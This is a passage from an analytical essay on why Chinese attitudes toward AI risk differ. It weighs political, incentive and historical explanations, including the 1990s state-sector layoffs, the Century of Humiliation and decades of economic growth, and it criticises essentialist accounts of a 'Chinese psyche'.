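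Some beliefs are hard to attribute to either culture or incentives. Graylin and colleagues found that people at Chinese laboratories define AGI as "smart enough to do human work", not as a conscious or godlike system. Anyone who thinks of AGI that way will probably find talk of human extinction far-fetched. The definition suits companies that sell tools for work, but an author like Bing Song might attribute it to a tradition that never idealized intelligence. It could also be how engineers everywhere think when they have a product to finish.

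The incentive explanation can also become impossible to disprove if its supporters attribute Chinese calm about AI risk to censorship and Chinese alarm to instructions from above. The weak version of the cultural explanation has the same problem. Supporters of either explanation need to specify in advance which people they expect to be worried, and how much.

### "The Party decides everything"

Careless versions of the incentive account replace the stereotype of the serene sage with that of the obedient subject, claiming that people in China are calm about AI because the Communist Party has told them to be. ChinaTalk, which explains Chinese anxieties about AI mainly through the labour market, warns that it is "not simply authoritarian censoriousness" that makes Chinese society respond differently. This is a criticism of crude political explanations, not cultural ones.

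The party does not act as a single body, either. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes authority over AI in China as spread across the internet regulator, several ministries, the economic planning commission, the police and the army, and finds authority similarly scattered in Washington.

People outside the government also influence official policy, resist it or ignore it. In April 2023 the internet regulator drafted rules that would have made developers guarantee the "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of all their training data and outputs, which was effectively impossible. Chinese scholars held round tables and published amendments, while Baidu and other companies lobbied quietly. Singer and Sheehan report that the regulator adopted many of their suggestions in the final rules in July. Start-ups planning to expand abroad often resist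 when central and local governments ask for a share of their equity. Ordinary customers queued for OpenClaw despite repeated official warnings.

The lack of independent unions is also poor evidence that Chinese workers are docile, since the authorities in Shenzhen have arrested people for trying to organise. A political explanation can therefore avoid the stereotype by describing what people try to do and what stops them.

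Policy depends, though, on who succeeds in influencing it and what they want. In 2023 scholars and companies pressed for lighter rules. In its rules on AI companions, the regulator also dropped requirements that industry would have found hard to meet. Most of the pressure from outside the leadership over catastrophic risks has come from scientists like Zeng Yi and Andrew Yao, who have prestige but no product whose commercial success the government needs.

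## Historical experience as an alternative explanation

Some writers explain Chinese attitudes to AI through events in China's modern history. Zilan Qian, who doubts that polls can distinguish enthusiasm from fear, points to the mass layoffs of the 1990s. Selina Xu emphasises China's defeats by foreign powers in the nineteenth century, and Nicholas Bequelin, of Yale Law School, emphasises the growth that began in the late 1970s. These explanations avoid some faults of explanations based on Confucius or the *I Ching*, because the events can be dated and affected some people much more than others. They also differ from explanations based on incentives, because lessons from the past may outlast the conditions in which people learned them.

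### The layoffs and the "last bus"

Qian (2026), in *Boarding China's Last Bus*, begins with the state-owned enterprises. The *danwei*, or work unit, provided its workers with housing, medical care, pensions and childcare, and even arranged dates. After the government committed itself to a market economy in 1992, many enterprises lost money, and by 1997 the government had decided to keep the strategic ones and let the rest merge or collapse. Its slogan was "reduce headcount, increase efficiency". Qian writes that more than 24 million state-sector workers had lost their jobs by the end of 1999, though she gives no source for the total. In Tiexi, an industrial district of the north-eastern city of Shenyang, half of the 300,000 industrial workers lost their jobs.

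According to Qian, the government opened re-employment centres and gave tax breaks to firms that hired laid-off workers, but the money often ran short or never arrived. Most of these workers were in their forties and fifties, while foreign companies wanted graduates or cheap young migrants from the countryside. Meanwhile, people on the south-eastern coast were getting rich. She argues that many of those left behind came to believe that only lazy or useless people had lost their jobs, and that the state encouraged this belief by talking less about the collective and more about self-improvement.

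Qian then discusses the anthropologist Xiang Biao, who has a wide youth following and a knack for popularising academic terms, according to Liu (2026) in *Xiang Biao on a Society at the Edge*. Qian says Xiang diagnosed a "last bus" mentality, the fear that anyone who misses the present chance to get ahead will miss everything. Officials described economic reform as irreversible, so workers saw no point in resisting it and tried to take part.

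In her Asterisk essay, Qian finds the same fear in later crazes. Around 2000, people thought they had to learn English, and tens of thousands gathered in stadiums to shout English phrases, a method called "Crazy English". In the late 2010s, millions learned to code or enrolled in computer science degrees, but graduates' job prospects then worsened. In 2023, people rushed to take AI courses. If Qian is right, some of the people who adopt AI most eagerly may be doing so out of fear.

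The earlier crazes matter to her argument because they could show that the mentality existed before anyone applied it to AI. But both have simpler explanations. English was a core subject in the university entrance examination, and technology companies paid more than other employers, so even a teenager whose family had never worked for the state had good reason to study English or coding. The AI courses are a better example because nobody had to take them, but the people selling them may have created some of the panic. Sixth Tone's *Q&A With Anthropologist Xiang Biao on Northeast China’s Overseas Migrants* attributes to Xiang a similar argument that middlemen created the demand for work abroad.

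### What Xiang heard in the north-east

Xiang did the fieldwork most relevant to Qian's argument between 2004 and 2008, among north-easterners preparing to work abroad. In *Suspension* (2021), Xiang reports that when an agent disappeared with someone's money, fellow villagers tended to jeer at the victim. A shopkeeper told him that the agents were capable people and the victims had simply lost out to them. This supports Qian's claim that people blamed individuals for their misfortunes. But the villagers were judging failed emigrants, and Qian, not Xiang, extends their attitude to laid-off workers and then to people facing AI.

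The fieldwork also supports her suspicion that a craze can hide reluctance. In *The Would-Be Migrant*, Xiang (2014) reports that people often asked, "If we had stable jobs in big companies, who would want to go overseas?" But they were talking about the jobs available at the time, not memories of the 1990s. In *Suspension*, Xiang attributes frantic work partly to weak welfare. More than 95% of Chinese citizens had medical insurance by the end of 2015, but benefits were low and most people had to save for treatment. A vegetable seller told him that people "sell life" to earn money now so that they can "buy life" later. If the rush to learn AI has a similar cause, people who have never heard of the layoffs might join it, and better insurance might calm them.

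*You've Got to Rely on Yourself . . . and the State!*, another of Xiang's studies, fits poorly with Qian's claim that people learned that nobody, not even the state, would back them up. It describes 71 people in Liaoning Province who each paid a recruiter nearly 40,000 yuan for jobs in South Korea in 2004 and then learned that their visas were fake. Twenty of them climbed onto a roof and threatened to jump. Another twenty knelt outside the city government's compound for three hours, and five went to Beijing to petition the ministries. They got back only part of their money. Yet Lin Feng, who had sold his grocery shop to pay the fee, told Xiang that the country would "certainly become better", and mentioned the end of rural levies and the introduction of free schooling.

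Lin lived in the region that the layoffs hit hardest and had lost almost everything, but he still trusted the central government. People like him might be calm about AI, rather than hiding their dread, because they expect Beijing to deal with it eventually.

Some of the mood that Qian describes may also be older than the layoffs. *Ambition and the sense of powerlessness among young Chinese* (UCLA International Institute, 2023) summarises a lecture in which Xiang said that young people's sense of powerlessness was curiously similar to what the young had felt before the reforms of the 1980s. If so, the feeling that people have no choice but to adapt need not come from the market reforms.

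### The Century of Humiliation

Chinese schools teach that the Qing dynasty closed the country to the outside world, missed the Industrial Revolution and so lost to the Europeans and the Japanese. The period of defeats that began with the Opium Wars in 1839 is known in China as the Century of Humiliation. In her essay for The Ideas Letter, Xu argues that people concluded from it that China must master technology or let others use it to conquer the country. When the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, spoke in 2025 of getting Chinese developers "addicted to the American technology stack", the remark reminded her of the opium trade. Xu leads research on China and AI policy for Eric Schmidt, whose own warnings about Chinese AI have helped promote the idea of a race.

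Chinese schoolchildren learn the lesson as a saying, "those who fall behind get beaten". Qian traces it to Stalin, who said it in 1931, and to Mao, who adapted it in 1956, though children may now think of it as part of their Chinese heritage.

In The Ideas Letter's *Shooting the Suns*, Bequelin describes how many Chinese thinkers looked for the cause of their country's weakness in Chinese civilization, while the reformer Kang Youwei disagreed. Kang took part in the failed Hundred Days' Reform of 1898, fled into exile and travelled through Asia, Europe and the United States. He concluded that a nation's strength depended on material power alone, and wrote that Europe's strength and China's weakness had "nothing to do with philosophy". He wanted the state to send students to learn from advanced countries and apply that knowledge to industry and the navy at home.

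Kang is evidence against the idea that Chinese thinkers have always explained themselves by their philosophy. He was a committed Confucian who wanted to make Confucianism a national religion, yet he denied that it explained China's position. However, he was writing about national power, and his opinion doesn't show why people today are calm about AI. Bequelin adds that Deng Xiaoping's prescriptions a century later were no different. They were similar, but two leaders of a poor country might both want foreign technology without one having influenced the other.

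Japan's experience makes it harder to attribute enthusiasm for AI to past humiliation. American warships forced Japan to open its ports in the 1850s, and its leaders also concluded that they had to industrialise or submit to foreigners. Yet in international polls the Japanese are among the least enthusiastic about AI products. Xu could reply that Chinese schools still teach this lesson in a way that Japanese schools do not. In that case the curriculum matters more than the defeats, and the explanation becomes partly political.

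### Forty years of growth

Most people in China over fifty have seen new technology arrive together with better food, housing and transport. Bequelin writes that between the late 1970s and the early 2020s the economy grew roughly a hundredfold and output per person nearly fiftyfold, and that this growth gave the country a distinctive confidence in progress. (The two figures don't quite agree, since the population grew by only about half.) Qian adds that China had no high-speed railways in 2003 and 50,000 km in 2025, and that many people went from cash to mobile payments without ever owning a bank card.

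This explanation fits the comparison between countries, because people in India and Indonesia, where living standards have also risen, are nearly as excited about AI as people in China. It fits the recent trend within China less well. Xu describes a slowing economy, collapsing property prices and stagnant salaries, and *On Sinopessimism, or Junkies of Futility* describes a society increasingly disenchanted with the promise of upward mobility. Yet Chinese respondents grew more favourable to AI products between 2022 and 2025. Forty good years may still influence people more than a few bad ones, or AI products may simply have improved.

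Qian and Bequelin also disagree about whether people's confidence is genuine. Bequelin thinks it is, while Qian thinks much of the apparent enthusiasm is fear. Both can be right about different people. But a writer who attributes hope to growth and fear to layoffs can explain any poll result afterwards, unless she says in advance which people should be hopeful and which afraid.

### Finding the people who learned the lesson

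A survey could test Qian's explanation by asking people in the same city, of similar age and education, whether they or their parents lost a state job in the 1990s. If Qian is right, those who say yes should be more afraid of missing out on AI. Neither she nor Xu nor Bequelin offers such a comparison. A poll with results by province would not be enough, because jobs are scarcer in the north-east now, and that might explain any extra anxiety there.

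Comparing generations is also difficult. A worker who lost her job at 45 in 1998 was 73 in 2026, and students who graduated from university in 2026 were born after she lost it. If direct experience mattered most, older people should be more anxious. The Tencent survey found that young people were more anxious about their occupations, but retired people have no occupation to lose. It would be fairer to ask people whether they feel they must master each new technology to avoid falling behind, since pensioners and students can both answer that.

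Qian believes that the "last bus" mentality has spread to every class and region, which would leave no unaffected group to compare with the rest. Its spread would also need an explanation, since the 24 million people laid off were only about one in fifty of the population. Parents might have passed the fear on to their children, but most people's parents did not lose a state job. The public could not easily have learned it from the historical record either, since, according to Qian, most accounts of the layoffs have been censored or left out, and television dramas celebrate the people who did well. Her claim that burning the records cannot erase the wound may be true of people who already have it, but it does not explain how others acquired the fear.

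Official slogans, rather than memories of the layoffs, could have spread the fear. In 2019 a leading state newspaper warned that "when the era discards you, it will not even say goodbye". If readers hurry to learn AI because of warnings like this, Qian's explanation becomes hard to distinguish from one based on state propaganda.

Qian's evidence from ordinary life is vivid but open to other readings. The writer Wu Xiaobo, who visited Tiexi in 2002, recorded the story of a father who killed himself after his wife complained that they couldn't afford shoes for their son's school sports day. Such stories show how much people suffered, but not what the survivors think of AI. Qian also discusses "New Boy", a cheerful 1999 song that mentions Windows 98. In January 2026, state media remade it as "New Bot" to celebrate AI and robots, but the remake flopped. Listeners kept playing the original, and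 one heard in it "pessimism hidden inside a melody that looks happy". But remakes fail for many reasons, and people who comment on a 27-year-old song are probably more nostalgic than most.

Foreign rust belts pose a further difficulty for Qian's explanation. She quotes the scholar Lyu Xinyu, who compared Tiexi's decline to that of the American Midwest and Germany's Ruhr. Workers there also lost their jobs, yet Americans and Germans are wary of AI, so mass layoffs do not by themselves lead people to embrace the next technology. Qian would presumably answer that Chinese workers could not stop or steer the changes and watched others get rich from them. This is plausible, but it makes political control and economic growth essential to her explanation.

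### "The Chinese psyche" under another name

The Century of Humiliation is an inherited story and the "last bus" mentality is a habit of thought, so explanations that rely on them are partly cultural, but they need not be essentialist. A historian can say when a habit began, who acquired it, how they passed it on and what might end it, and evidence can disprove each of these claims. Attributing the same habit to an ancient outlook that all Chinese people share leaves far fewer claims to test.

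Cai (2025) argues in *The Cultural Politics of Artificial Intelligence in China* that commercial motives drive much of China's AI development, but that Leninist and Maoist vocabulary, values and institutions also influence it. This is a cultural explanation, but the traditions it cites are about a century old at most, and many of the people who brought them to China left records.

Xiang asks whether Lin Feng's faith in Beijing comes from an older tradition. People in imperial China often held a similar belief, that the emperor was good and only his officials were corrupt. Xiang accepts that petitioning has a long history, but he thinks today's faith comes from the three decades of socialism after 1949, which gave ordinary people a close and sometimes frightening relationship with the state that they had never had with a distant emperor.

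The essays on AI are less careful. Xu writes that "in the Chinese psyche" technology is not an enemy that people can defeat, and that everyday Chinese people, unlike many in the West, don't think about concentrations of power when they think of AI. Liu Shengyu, the DeepSeek researcher, does fear such a concentration, though he is not a typical member of the public. Xu also says that people "remember" how slowly China industrialised during the Opium Wars, but everyone alive today learned about this from teachers, films and relatives, and some surely paid more attention than others.

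Qian says that Chinese optimism is neither uniform nor unwavering, but she also writes that history has taught "the Chinese" that they can cope only by changing themselves. The 71 swindled workers instead shouted at officials. Bequelin traces the state's wish to watch over society back to the Shang dynasty, more than 3,000 years ago. He also suggests that AI sounds more ordinary in Chinese because the word for "artificial" combines the characters for "person" and "work". But the English word comes from the Latin for craftsmanship, and many English speakers still worry about AI.

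Writers who explain Chinese attitudes through history also choose which events to cite, much as others choose passages from the classics. In the Great Leap Forward, which began in 1958, Mao's government had people smelt steel in backyard furnaces to catch up with Britain, and tens of millions died in the famine that followed. If the Chinese dreaded AI, a writer could say they had learned from this what happens when a state rushes to modernise and nobody can object. Xu met middle-aged technology entrepreneurs who remembered hunger and the chaos of the Cultural Revolution, and who feared that AI might bring both back if China adopted it too slowly or too fast.

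### Jobs, national strength and extinction

A worker who lost her job in Tiexi learned how suddenly a livelihood can disappear. The layoffs may therefore help to explain why people hurry to learn AI, but they have little bearing on how likely anyone thinks human extinction is, because they taught workers nothing about whether a machine more intelligent than people would obey them. Xu thinks that people in China feel about a year behind the United States in AI and that AGI does not seem imminent to most of them, which is more relevant to their views on extinction.

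The Century of Humiliation is more relevant to what people would give up to avoid a catastrophe than to how likely they think one is. Two officials might agree on the chance that AI will escape human control, but the one who believes that backward countries get conquered will be less willing to accept a pause. This could help explain why many respondents to Zeng and Sun's survey saw a risk to human existence and still wanted to develop strong AI. But Americans who oppose regulation also say they must not lose the race, so people can hold this view without China's history of foreign invasion.
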